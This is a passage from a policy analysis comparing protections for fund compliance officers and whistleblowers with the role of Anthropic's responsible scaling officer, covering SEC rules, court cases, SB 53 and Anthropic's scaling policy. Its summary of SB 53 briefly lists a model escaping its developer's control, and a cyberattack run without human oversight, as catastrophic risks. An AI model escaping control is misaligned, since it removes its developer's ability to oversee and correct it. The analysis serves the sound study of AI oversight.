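Shares in the adviser are a particular problem, because independent directors may not own any, but no rule stops the CCO from holding much of their wealth in them. Some officers told the Independent Directors Council that owning shares gave them a reason to catch problems early, since markets and regulators punish advisers that have scandals. Investors did withdraw money from many of the fund groups named in the 2003 investigations, but only after the misconduct was discovered, so an officer with shares also has a reason to hope that a serious problem never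 becomes public. Some boards forbid share awards. Others allow them in order to keep a good officer, or pay a bonus over several years instead.

### Five employment models

The rule allows many arrangements, which the Forum groups into five models.

| Model | Who the officer works for | Advantages | Conflicts and drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund only | The fund, or certain funds in a group | Independent of the adviser; can give the funds full attention | Lacks direct access to information; has difficulty influencing decisions |
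| Shared | Both the fund and the adviser, as CCO of each | Close to operations; relies less on the adviser for information | Divided time; fund and adviser may disagree about a compliance problem |
| Dual function | The adviser, in another post such as CRO or general counsel | Knows the adviser's business well | Divided time; conflicting duties; uncertainty over legal privilege if the officer is general counsel |
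| Service provider | Another firm that serves the fund, such as the administrator | Knows that firm's operations; has a different view of the adviser; experience with several boards | Not at the adviser every day; other duties; conflict if the fund and the officer's employer disagree |
| Consultant | An outside firm or person, probably serving unrelated funds too | Affordable for small funds; experience with several boards | Not at the adviser every day; divided time |

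The Forum does not recommend one model for every fund. A fund with many hard-to-value assets may prefer a shared officer, who can watch the adviser price them. A very large fund group may need an officer who works only for its funds, or even for just some of them. A small fund may be able to afford a good officer only by hiring a consultant.

The fund-only model offers the most independence, but the experience the Independent Directors Council describes supports some of the SEC's worries about it. The adviser's employees may regard a fund-only officer with suspicion and take their concerns to the adviser's own lawyers or compliance staff instead. Such officers therefore commonly have an informal line to a senior person at the adviser who helps them get access, which leaves them relying on the goodwill of the company they oversee. A shared officer hears more but answers to both the fund and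 the adviser, each of which may want to hear about a problem first. Economists have also tried to work out formally how much information an officer should give up for independence. The two directors' groups base their advice on experience, and do not show that officers under one model prevent more violations than officers under another.

The dual-function model most closely resembles the position of Anthropic's first two RSOs, who were also senior executives. The Forum's remedies for the model's conflicts of interest are mostly discussions between the officer and the board, with dismissal by the board as a last resort. This is a weak safeguard if the officer's other post brings more money and status than the compliance post.

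### Weaker rules for advisers and swaps firms

In the same release, the SEC adopted Rule 206(4)-7 for advisers, including those that manage no mutual funds. An adviser registered with the SEC must have written compliance policies, review them every year and designate a CCO to administer them. The SEC wanted this officer, like a fund's CCO, to be competent and senior enough to make colleagues comply. But the rule does not require a board to approve the officer's appointment or pay, and it does not require the officer to report annually to directors or meet with them privately. Nor does it protect the officer from removal or ban undue influence on the officer. A small adviser can give the title to one of its owners.

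The most likely reason for the difference is that an adviser need not have independent directors, so the SEC had no obvious group to give a veto to. One person may hold both posts but be protected only in the fund post. The adviser could remove that person from the adviser post without a vote of the fund's board, leaving them in the fund post without the daily information that justified having one person do both jobs.

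Regulators have also written CCO rules for firms that deal in swaps, which are contracts in which two parties exchange payments linked to, for example, an interest rate or a company's risk of default. The SEC regulates swaps based on single securities, loans or narrow groups of securities. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates most others, along with the repositories that store data on them.

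| Firm | CCO reports to | Who must approve removal | Separate vote of independent directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual fund (SEC) | Board | Board | Yes |
| Investment adviser (SEC) | No rule | No rule | No |
| Security-based swap dealer (SEC) | Board or senior officer | Majority of the board | No |
| Swap dealer (CFTC) | Board or senior officer | Board or senior officer | No |
| Swap data repository (CFTC) | Board or senior officer | Board, if there is one | No |

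A removal clause can give a CCO little protection, as the CFTC's rule for swap dealers shows. Only the board or the senior officer may remove the CCO, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2013). The CFTC later defined the senior officer as the chief executive or an equivalent, according to Mondaq's *CFTC Amends Chief Compliance Officer Duties and Annual Report Requirements*. The chief executive, whose decisions may matter most, can therefore dismiss the CCO without the board's approval, although a head of trading cannot.

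Some of the swaps rules are stronger than the fund rule in other respects. The eCFR's *Designation of chief compliance officer for security-based swap dealers* requires the CCO's annual report to go to the SEC as well as the board. The report must describe the money and staff available for compliance and any material shortage of them, so an employer that gives the department too little of either must expect the SEC to read about it. According to the text at FindLaw, a swap data repository must notify the CFTC within two business days of removing its CCO. Its directors may read the CCO's annual report before the CFTC does, but may not require changes. The CCO also may not be general counsel or work in the legal department, whereas fund boards can accept a CCO who does.

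The SEC has also extended the fund rule's ban on undue influence to security-based swap dealers. It had considered a ban in 2016 but decided that board control over pay and removal was enough. It proposed one in December 2021 and adopted it on 7 June 2023, and the ban took effect on 29 August, according to Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC Adopts Final Rules to Address Security-Based Swaps Fraud*. The SEC (2025) still listed it as a final rule in June 2025.

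Industry groups argued that the ban was unnecessary, because an officer who answers to the board or the senior officer, and whom only a board majority can remove, has no reason to give in to anyone else. The SEC replied that people with no power over the officer's job can also do harm. A trader might, for example, give the officer false documents to hide a large position. The groups also feared that staff would be afraid to argue with the officer. The SEC answered that good-faith disagreement remains lawful, but it refused to limit the ban to deliberate lies about important facts. Anyone designing a similar post can learn from this exchange that protecting an officer from dismissal does not prevent colleagues from deceiving the officer.

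In October 2026 the SEC proposed making it easier for funds under the same manager to trade bonds with one another. Such trades carry a risk that the manager will favour one fund at another's expense. Directors oversee them now, but the proposal would shift that oversight to the CCO, according to WilmerHale's *Long Awaited SEC Proposal Would Restore Fixed-Income Cross Trading for Registered Funds* (2026). In many funds, the CCO would then be checking trades arranged by their own employer.

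### What the protection depends on

A fund's independent directors can side with the CCO against the adviser without acting against the organisation they serve, because they owe their duties to the fund. They also own no shares in the adviser and have their own legal reasons to want to hear about problems. Directors of an ordinary company oversee the business that profits from the disputed product. If they can veto the dismissal of an AI safety officer, that power will protect the officer only as far as they are willing to disappoint the executives and perhaps the shareholders.

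Rule 38a-1's treatment of unit investment trusts shows why the board matters. These funds hold a largely fixed set of investments and have no board of directors, so the rule gives the power to approve the CCO's removal to the principal underwriter or the depositor, the firm that sets up the trust. That leaves a business with a commercial interest in the trust to protect the CCO.

SEC inspections matter because directors can act only on what they learn. A fund must keep the CCO's reports and other compliance records for at least five years, and the SEC says the company cannot withhold them as confidential legal advice. An examiner can therefore compare what the officer told the board with what happened on the trading desk. The SEC also considered requiring outside experts to review compliance, and left that option open in case the rule proved too weak. AI developers would need a similar outside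 check, since a board that hears about a model's dangers only from company staff has no independent way to tell whether the staff have left something out.

The CCO can also cite a law, because although much of what the officer enforces is the fund's own policy, the fund is legally required to adopt and implement that policy. For example, many funds had told investors in their prospectuses that they restricted market timing, and the SEC held that funds ignoring such statements violated the laws against fraud. Rule 38a-1 then required funds to have procedures for keeping that promise. Legislatures can likewise require AI developers to write and follow safety frameworks, but whoever enforces such a law will need staff who can judge whether a developer has tested a model properly.

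## Dismissal and personal liability in statute and in court

Most compliance officers, including the CCOs of investment advisers, have no equivalent of the fund rule's removal clause. An officer who is dismissed after objecting to something has to rely on employment law. In most of the United States, the default is employment at will, which lets an employer dismiss someone for any reason or none unless a statute, a contract or a judge-made exception forbids it.

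### A hedge fund's compliance officer

Joseph Sullivan was CCO of Peconic, two affiliated New York advisers loosely known as a hedge fund. He was also its executive vice president, treasurer, secretary and chief operating officer, and said he owned 15 per cent of it. William Harnisch was the chief executive and majority owner.

Sullivan alleged that Harnisch had sold stock for himself and his family ahead of sales by Peconic's clients, a practice called front-running. Sullivan confronted him and insisted that he reverse the trades. Harnisch yelled at him and refused, and Peconic fired Sullivan days later. The two men were also arguing about money, and Peconic fired Sullivan within hours of his lawyer's protest against a plan to eliminate his stake. On appeal, the judges did not settle which dispute led to the firing, because they first had to decide whether Sullivan could sue over the trades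 at all.

In *Sullivan v Harnisch* (2012), five of the seven judges on the New York Court of Appeals held that Sullivan, Peconic's chief compliance officer (CCO), could not sue over his dismissal. New York had recognised one exception to employment at will, in a 1992 case about a law firm that dismissed a lawyer for insisting that it report a colleague's misconduct. The majority reasoned that ethical practice was the whole point of that lawyer's job and that the legal profession regulates itself. Sullivan did not work among fellow members of such a profession, they said, and with four other titles he was not a full-time compliance officer. Federal law required Peconic to have a CCO, but the majority thought that Congress should create any remedy for dismissing one.

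Chief Judge Lippman, dissenting, thought the decision would teach compliance officers to stay quiet. He also pointed out that an employer could now escape the exception by giving the officer more job titles. I think most readers would agree with him about the titles, since Sullivan would still have had to prove that Peconic fired him for his compliance work. The majority's reasoning would be a problem for an RSO who is also a senior executive.

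Cleary Gottlieb's *New York's Employment At-Will Doctrine Puts Private Company Compliance Personnel At Risk* (2012) called New York an outlier because it lacked an exception for dismissals that violate public policy.

New York's legislature has since added much of the protection that the court refused. Amendments to section 740 of the state's Labor Law, in force since January 2022, protect employees who report or object to conduct they reasonably believe is illegal. Telling a supervisor is enough, even if reporting was part of the employee's job. A court can order reinstatement, back pay and, for wilful retaliation, punitive damages. On the facts he alleged, Sullivan could probably sue under this section today.

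### Reporting to the boss and reporting to the SEC

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars publicly traded companies from dismissing employees for reporting suspected securities fraud or breaches of SEC rules, even if they told only a supervisor. In *Robinson v. Morgan Stanley* (2010), the Labor Department's review board held that the Act protects such reports even when they are part of the employee's ordinary duties. Without that ruling, the Act would do little for compliance staff, because reporting is their job. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 is more generous, offering double back pay and allowing years rather than months to sue.

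Paul Somers told senior managers at Digital Realty, a property company, that his supervisor had eliminated internal controls, and he alleged that the company fired him for it. He sued under the more generous Dodd-Frank Act seven months later, too late for Sarbanes-Oxley's 180-day limit. According to SCOTUSblog's *Whistling while you work is whistling in the wind*, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 2018 that Dodd-Frank did not protect him, because it defines a whistleblower as someone who has given information to the SEC. Somers's side objected that auditors and lawyers who must report internally would lose protection. The Court answered that they would keep it if they also told the SEC before the employer retaliated.

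A compliance officer who goes first to the chief executive and then to the board, as most companies would want, can therefore rely only on Sarbanes-Oxley during that time, and even that may not apply at a private firm.

Trevor Murray, a strategist at the Swiss bank UBS, brought a Sarbanes-Oxley claim over his dismissal. He wrote research on bonds backed by commercial mortgages, and SEC rules required him to write it independently of the bank's traders. In December 2011 and January 2012, he told a supervisor that two traders were pressing him to support their strategies. UBS dismissed him about a month after the second report. A jury found for him in 2017, and the award was $903,300.

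An employee in Murray's position must first show that the report was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal. The employer then has to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The federal appeals court in New York overturned the verdict because the jury did not have to find that UBS intended to retaliate. In 2024 the Supreme Court reversed, holding that an employee need not prove that the employer acted out of prejudice or animus. This matters for compliance officers because a chief executive can dismiss one without malice, to get a product launched.

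In the Second Circuit's *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), two of three appeals judges then found another fault, that the trial judge had defined a contributing factor as anything that "tended to affect in any way" the dismissal. They held that a report must actually help to cause the dismissal. If a company only asks its lawyers about the risk of a suit before dismissing someone, the report has affected the decision without contributing to it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case again in November 2025, according to Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower’s Jury Award* (2025). The trial judge ordered a full retrial the following February, and the suit settled three weeks later, according to Law360's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC et al* (2026). Murray had first sued in 2012, according to Bloomberg Law's *UBS Settles With Ex-Strategist Who Claimed to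 Be Whistleblower* (2026).

### Awards that compliance staff must usually wait for

Under Dodd-Frank, whistleblowers also receive between 10 and 30 per cent of what the authorities collect, if the penalties exceed $1 million. Under an SEC rule, eCFR's *§ 240.21F-4 Other definitions*, information generally does not qualify for an award if an employee whose main duties are compliance or internal audit obtained it through that work. The rule also generally excludes what directors and officers learn from others' allegations or through the company's compliance procedures.

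The restriction does not apply if the employee reasonably believes that telling the SEC is necessary to prevent conduct likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or investors, or that the company is obstructing an investigation. It also stops applying 120 days after the employee takes the information to the audit committee, the chief legal officer, the CCO or a supervisor. In April 2015 the SEC awarded more than $1.4 million to a compliance officer who had reason to fear substantial injury to the company or its investors.

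The waiting period gives a company time to correct a problem and discourages compliance staff from saving up discoveries for a reward. But under the Digital Realty ruling, Dodd-Frank's protection begins only when an officer reports to the SEC, so an officer who waits 120 days may be dismissed before it applies. Sullivan lost his job within days of objecting, and Murray within weeks. An officer who goes to the SEC at once is protected against retaliation but may have to give up the award.

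### The European data protection officer

These American statutes make some dismissals unlawful, but an employer can still fire the officer, who then has to sue. Even an officer who wins reinstatement will have been absent when the company made the disputed decision. Under the fund rule, by contrast, the board votes before any removal, and the CCO does not have to prove why management wanted it.

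European law takes a middle course with data protection officers, who monitor how organisations handle personal information. Article 38(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids an organisation to instruct the officer on how to perform their tasks, or to dismiss or penalise them for performing those tasks. The officer reports directly to top management. Unlike an American whistleblower, the officer need not have reported a violation to be protected. For example, a company may not dismiss the officer for advising against a lawful but careless use of customers' data, because giving such advice is part of the job.

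The article allows employers to dismiss the officer for other reasons, but member states may give the officer more protection. In Germany, an employer that must have a data protection officer can end the officer's employment only for just cause, meaning a reason serious enough to justify dismissal without notice. The German company Leistritz dismissed its officer, who also headed its legal department, in a reorganisation that moved data protection to an outside provider. In *Leistritz* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice held that Germany could prohibit such a dismissal even if it was unrelated to the officer's work. However, the court said national law must not force an organisation to keep an officer who is no longer qualified or does not do the job properly.

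The Court repeated this in *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), which concerned an officer who also chaired the company's works council, the body that represents employees. It added that officers have a conflict of interest if they hold another post that involves deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data. National courts must decide case by case whether such a conflict exists. An RSO who also helped decide which models to build, and how, would have a similar conflict, although the GDPR does not apply to that post.

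The German rule is closest in effect to the fund rule, but a court rather than a board decides whether the officer can be dismissed. That helps an officer whose directors side with management. It also makes a mediocre officer harder to replace, which is a drawback if a company's safety depends on the officer's technical judgement.

### When the officer is the defendant

The SEC can also charge a compliance officer for failing to object. In a November 2015 speech, Andrew Ceresney, then the SEC's director of enforcement, said the agency generally charged CCOs in three situations: when they had taken part in misconduct unrelated to their compliance work, obstructed or misled the SEC, or shown a "wholesale failure" to carry out their responsibilities.

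Few people object to the first two. The third is harder to apply, as the SEC's 2015 case against BlackRock Advisors shows. A portfolio manager there had his own energy business, and the SEC found that the firm lacked adequate written policies on employees' outside activities. It charged the CCO with causing that failure but did not accuse him of profiting from it. He paid $60,000 without admitting or denying the findings. Daniel Gallagher, a commissioner who voted against the case, argued that such charges would discourage CCOs from taking ownership of their firms' policies, because they could reduce their risk of liability by taking on less responsibility.

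Eight years later the SEC still had no official framework for these decisions. Mark Uyeda, another commissioner, complained in a 2023 speech (reproduced by BrokeAndBroker) that compliance staff had to guess at the SEC's reasoning from brief settlement orders. He cited a survey by the National Society of Compliance Professionals in which nearly three-quarters of respondents worried that regulators were expanding compliance officers' personal liability. This shows that the worry is widespread, but not that it leads good candidates to turn the job down. The New York City Bar Association has proposed a framework that would count a lack of resources in the officer's favour, which seems fair where executives control the budget.

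Shareholders can also sue officers on a company's behalf. In *In re McDonald's* (2023), they alleged that David Fairhurst, McDonald's global head of human resources, had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. The Delaware Court of Chancery held that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. Officers must try in good faith to gather the information they need within their own areas, and must deal with red flags there or report them upward. They may also have to report a sufficiently serious red flag outside their areas. Officers are liable only if they acted in bad faith, not for honest mistakes or ordinary carelessness.

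Personal liability can strengthen an officer who has to bring a chief executive bad news, because the officer can say that the law requires the report. But the McDonald's duty does not stop the chief executive from dismissing the officer for it. An officer with heavy liability and little job security may prefer to leave quietly, or to write memos that protect the officer more than the public.

Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware corporations, so the duty extends to any of their safety officers who are corporate officers. The duty would matter most where the red flag points to a breach of law. Delaware judges have been reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to monitor ordinary business risk, as in the 2009 Citigroup case, where shareholders sued over the bank's losses on subprime mortgages. An RSO who kept quiet about a dangerous but lawful model might therefore face little legal risk.

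### California's protection for AI safety staff

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers at AI developers if they are "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An RSO almost certainly qualifies, but it is less clear how many other people do. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a court could include everyone who works on information security or only part of the safety team.

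Earlier drafts also covered contractors, board members and corporate officers. Legislators removed those groups in early September 2025, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. An RSO who is an executive on the payroll should still count as an employee, but an outside tester the RSO hires to examine a model probably does not.

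The statute, as published on FindLaw, protects employees who disclose information that they have reasonable cause to believe shows either of two things. The first is that the developer has broken SB 53's requirements, which include following its published safety framework. The second is that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a "catastrophic risk". Employees may tell a manager, a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, California's attorney general or a federal authority, but the statute doesn't list journalists.

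Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must take one of a few forms, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the definition excludes a cyberattack directed by a person, however large, and a model that threatens hundreds of lives in separate incidents.

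As under Sarbanes-Oxley, once an employee who sues shows that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. Lawyers disagree about whether the employee can win damages. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) advises employers that the remedies include damages, whereas Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that the law omits compensatory and punitive damages. The section provides for legal fees and injunctions and has no clause on damages, although it preserves remedies under other laws. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, a trivial sum for a large AI developer.

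The injunction may matter more to an RSO than the money. A judge must grant appropriate relief once there is reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, and must consider whether the dismissal would deter other employees from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal. If judges use this power to reinstate people, an RSO could be back at work while the release was still in dispute, rather than fourteen years later.

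Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously, and must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors every quarter. Anonymity is of little use to an RSO, because everyone would recognise their objections. But the process brings concerns to the board even if the chief executive would rather withhold them.

### Other laws and pending bills

New York's section 740 is broader than SB 53 in that it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if no law has been broken, and sets no minimum number of deaths. It also covers many independent contractors. However, it is a general employment law, and an RSO employed in San Francisco cannot rely on it.

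In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It covers contractors, shareholders and board members, as well as relatives who could face retaliation at work. The directive protects a report of danger only if the report concerns a breach. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so releasing a model without adequate precautions may be a breach.

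Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would set a broader standard, protecting employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that federal law has used similar wording for government employees for decades without requiring a catastrophe. The bill would also stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2025), its remedies include reinstatement and double back pay, and it was still in committee in June 2026. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

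The protections remained proposals in August. By early December, Congress also had three bills before it that would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), so SB 53's employee protections could remain in force alongside them.

### An RSO who objects to a lawful release

Suppose a responsible scaling officer (RSO) concludes that a finished model would help criminals shut down hospitals' computers. The company's framework sets no threshold for human-directed attacks, and the company has met all its legal duties. The RSO tells the chief executive not to release the model and loses the job.

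| Law or bill | Would it cover this objection? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | No | The RSO has reported no securities fraud or breach of SEC rules |
| Dodd-Frank | No | The RSO has not told the SEC about a securities violation |
| SB 53 | Probably not | A person directs the attack, and the company has followed its framework |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Probably, for someone employed in New York | The danger need not be illegal |
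| EU whistleblower directive | Only with reason to suspect a breach | Poor mitigation of systemic risk could be one |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Probably, if Congress passed it | The danger need not be illegal |

Slightly different facts would change the answer in California. If the framework had promised to hold back such a model, releasing it would break SB 53, and the RSO would be protected however few people were at risk. The same would be true if the company had misled the public about its safeguards. If the model could carry out the attack without human oversight and kill more than 50 people, the RSO could rely on the catastrophic-risk clause. A company can therefore narrow its RSO's protection by making fewer promises in its framework. Anthropic's policy against retaliation may cover more, but the company can amend it.

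SB 53 protects a covered RSO for disclosing information, but an RSO's most important act may be to withhold approval. Even if the chief executive has already read every test result, reporting them may still be protected. California's Supreme Court held in 2023, in a case about unpaid wages, that an employee can "disclose" a violation the employer already knows about, and judges may well read the same word in SB 53 the same way. An RSO would be safer writing an objection that sets out the evidence than simply refusing to sign.

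The company could also say it dismissed the RSO for poor judgement. People can honestly disagree about what safety tests show, and an employer may legitimately replace someone who is consistently too cautious or misreads the results. Clear and convincing evidence is a demanding standard, but a judge with no expertise in AI would have to decide whether the company had lost confidence in the officer's judgement or disliked the officer's conclusion.

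## What AI developers' own documents give their safety officers

Statute law would protect an RSO who opposed a lawful release only in patches, so most of the officer's security has to come from what the company has written down. The current text at Anthropic is version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since 8 July 2026. In it Anthropic undertakes to keep the post of RSO filled and gives the holder six duties:

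- propose updates to the policy as needed
- approve relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, on the basis of the company's risk assessments
- review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy
- oversee how the company implements the policy, including whether it allocates enough resources
- receive and deal with reports that someone may have broken the policy
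- make the judgement calls on what the policy means and how it applies

On paper, the RSO has more authority than most compliance officers. Under the Sentencing Guidelines, a company should give its compliance officer adequate resources, whereas the RSO oversees how resources are allocated. The RSO's approval is also part of the release process, while a fund's CCO cannot stop a trade. The RSO's review of contracts may matter as much, because a sales team could otherwise promise a partner a model, or looser safeguards on one, before anyone had assessed the danger.

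Some of the RSO's duties conflict. An RSO who has approved a release may later receive a complaint that it broke the policy, and may then settle the complaint by ruling on what the policy means. The RSO has the same conflict of interest as a bank CRO who helps approve loans, but also has the power to interpret the policy.

### From risk assessment to decision

Anthropic sets out its main decisions in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each one covers the models the company has released and some that it uses only internally, and explains whether their benefits justify their risks. In-house experts write the draft, then colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders look for weaknesses in it. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the RSO, who jointly make what the policy calls the "ultimate determination".

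The two of them decide first, then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five people with no financial stake in Anthropic who elect most of the company's directors. Passing on the criticism is a safeguard, since the directors can see whether the company's own experts objected. But by then, acting on it means reversing the chief executive publicly or nearly so, which directors find harder than asking for another month of tests before the decision.

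The order changes when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because other developers' models pose similar dangers. The board and the Trust must then both explicitly approve the Risk Report. The extra check is sensible here because the argument is available whenever a competitor has released something comparable, and executives under commercial pressure will find it attractive. But the policy does not specify who decides whether the argument plays a "major role". Presumably the chief executive and the RSO do, since they approve the report, and they could avoid the vote by basing their case on the model's own safety. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks the related question of who makes sure the company has obtained the required approvals before it proceeds.

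If Anthropic publicly releases a model between Risk Reports that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of the new model's risks. The policy sets out a sequence of drafting, criticism, approval and notice to the board for Risk Reports, but does not clearly apply it to these separate analyses. For releases between reports, the safeguard is the RSO's general duty to approve "relevant" decisions, and the RSO apparently also judges which decisions are relevant.

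The RSO can act without the chief executive in one situation. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review of a Risk Report on a "highly capable" model if the public version leaves out information that an outside safety researcher would need. A model is highly capable, roughly, if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. The RSO, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each judge that the omissions are serious enough to require a review. An RSO who had lost an argument about such a model could therefore have independent experts review a nearly complete report, and Anthropic would ask them to comment publicly within 30 days. The review would not delay the release, and it is compulsory only above this very high threshold. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request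 a review of any Risk Report.

### Complaints, board updates and outside checks

Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches of the policy, by name or anonymously, to a choice of recipients that includes the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. The company promises to investigate promptly, correct what it finds, keep a record and protect whoever made the report from retaliation. In March 2026 Anthropic published the fuller internal policy behind this process, which had added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

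The board receives quarterly updates on these reports, substantiated or not, and must hear promptly about any substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk. If a report concerns the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member, so the RSO cannot be its only judge.

The scaling policy has no matching clause for a report about the chief executive, who shares responsibility for the decisions that staff are most likely to complain about. It also doesn't require the RSO to deliver the quarterly updates. The policy's wording is that "we" will provide them, so the general counsel or the chief executive could do so instead. By contrast, the 2010 exception to the Sentencing Guidelines applies only if the officer has an express right to speak to the board in person.

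About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside party to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. Because the reviewer checks only procedure, it could confirm that both executives approved a Risk Report and sent it to the board on time without judging whether the model was safe. The review is still useful because missed steps are often the first visible sign that a control has lapsed, and an outsider has less reason than a colleague to overlook them. The policy requires outside reviewers of Risk Reports to publish their findings, but it does not require the procedural reviewer to do so.

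Sharing risk reports widely among staff is a cruder check but may be just as effective. Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, any of whom could notice if two executives had described the evidence too favorably. Until July 2026, it shared them with all staff who had regular clearance. The company attributed the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information.

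### What the policy leaves out

The policy does not specify who appoints the RSO, sets the officer's pay or may remove the officer. It gives the RSO no right to meet directors without executives present. It also does not cover the most important case, in which the chief executive wants to release a model and the RSO does not.

Read literally, a determination by "the CEO and RSO" needs both of them, so an RSO could hold back a model by not agreeing. That veto would be a stronger power than anything in the SEC's fund rule. But nothing in the policy prevents the CEO from appointing a new RSO who agrees, so the veto's strength depends on how reluctant the CEO is to do that. A fund's CCO has a secure post but no veto.

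The text can also be read less literally. In many companies, two executives decide things "jointly" on the shared understanding that the senior one prevails. An RSO who had worked under that understanding for years would have trouble invoking the literal text in the week of a launch.

A few sentences would fill the gap. The policy could, for instance, require that any disagreement go to the board and that the model be held back until the directors had voted. Sharma advises boards generally to specify who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it and who can override it, and to have whoever overrides it record the reasons before the release. He also wants the finance chief to work out in advance what a 90-day delay would cost, so that the company can afford to pause. Discussions of AI governance include this kind of advice too rarely. It is good advice because an RSO's objection is much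 easier to accept if the company has already budgeted for the delay.

Anthropic may have dealt with some of these points in employment contracts or committee charters. Private terms can protect an officer, but outsiders cannot rely on them, and an RSO in a dispute cannot easily appeal to them in public.

### Co-founders as safety officers

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, was the first RSO. In October 2024 the company announced that Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and its chief science officer, would succeed him. Version 3.4 describes the post but doesn't name who holds it.

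There is a serious argument for making a founder the responsible scaling officer. A chief executive can easily dismiss an ordinary employee, but pushing out a co-founder would alarm staff, investors and the press. A founder also understands the technology, knows where to look for trouble and can get straight answers from research teams. The SEC worried that a fund's CCO from outside the adviser would be poorly informed and have little influence, problems a co-founder does not have.

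Anthropic's founders have also had formal power since the company's share sale in November 2026. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a single "Class F" share, held by a company the seven co-founders own, that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. If most of the co-founders cannot agree, the share's votes follow the split among public shareholders. A co-founder who serves as RSO therefore has a say in the controlling vote, as does the chief executive.

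The same article reports that each co-founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into a public benefit fund, which implies that each founder owns about 1.4 per cent. If the share price fell by one dollar, each founder's stake would lose about $240 million in value. The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, but the fifth they keep would still lose about $48 million, and a founder may also care a good deal about how much the pledged shares are worth to the causes that receive them.

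Anthropic bars external reviewers of its Risk Reports, and those reviewers' superiors, from having a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. A co-founder serving as responsible scaling officer could not meet that standard for the reports he or she approves.

Large shareholdings give an RSO some reason for caution, because a disaster would hurt the share price. But a shareholder can lose no more than the value of the shares, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who own none. A delay also costs the shareholder money with near certainty, while the disaster it might prevent is improbable in any given release.

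A chief science officer who serves as RSO has another conflict, which would remain even if he owned no shares. He helps direct the research that produces the models, so he assesses the danger of his own department's work, much like a data protection officer who also decides how a company uses personal data.

A founder is probably more able than a mid-level employee to win an argument with the chief executive, but less inclined to start one. Any protection a founder has also comes from personal standing, which does not pass to a successor hired for the post. The successor takes on the same six duties and will need the written safeguards that a founder could do without.

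### Who sits above the RSO at Anthropic

Anthropic's board would be better placed than most to protect an RSO as a fund's independent directors protect a CCO. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, the Trust holds a special share that generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Trust elects four of the seven directors and the founders' voting power decides the other three. The trustees hold no equity and are independent of management and investors, according to the announcement of Ben Bernanke's appointment to the Trust (Anthropic, 2026). The board also has a safety and risk committee that helps oversee model safety and security.

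Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people affected by its conduct and a stated public purpose. Because the law requires only a balance, directors would have a good legal answer to angry shareholders whether they supported an RSO at the cost of a quarter's revenue or overruled the RSO. Experts interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) thought the structure gave the company wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society.

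The prospectus also identifies Anthropic as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempt such companies from having a majority of independent directors and independent committees for pay and nominations. Anthropic does not have to use these exemptions, but because it can, the rules do not guarantee an independent committee that could set an executive RSO's pay in place of the chief executive.

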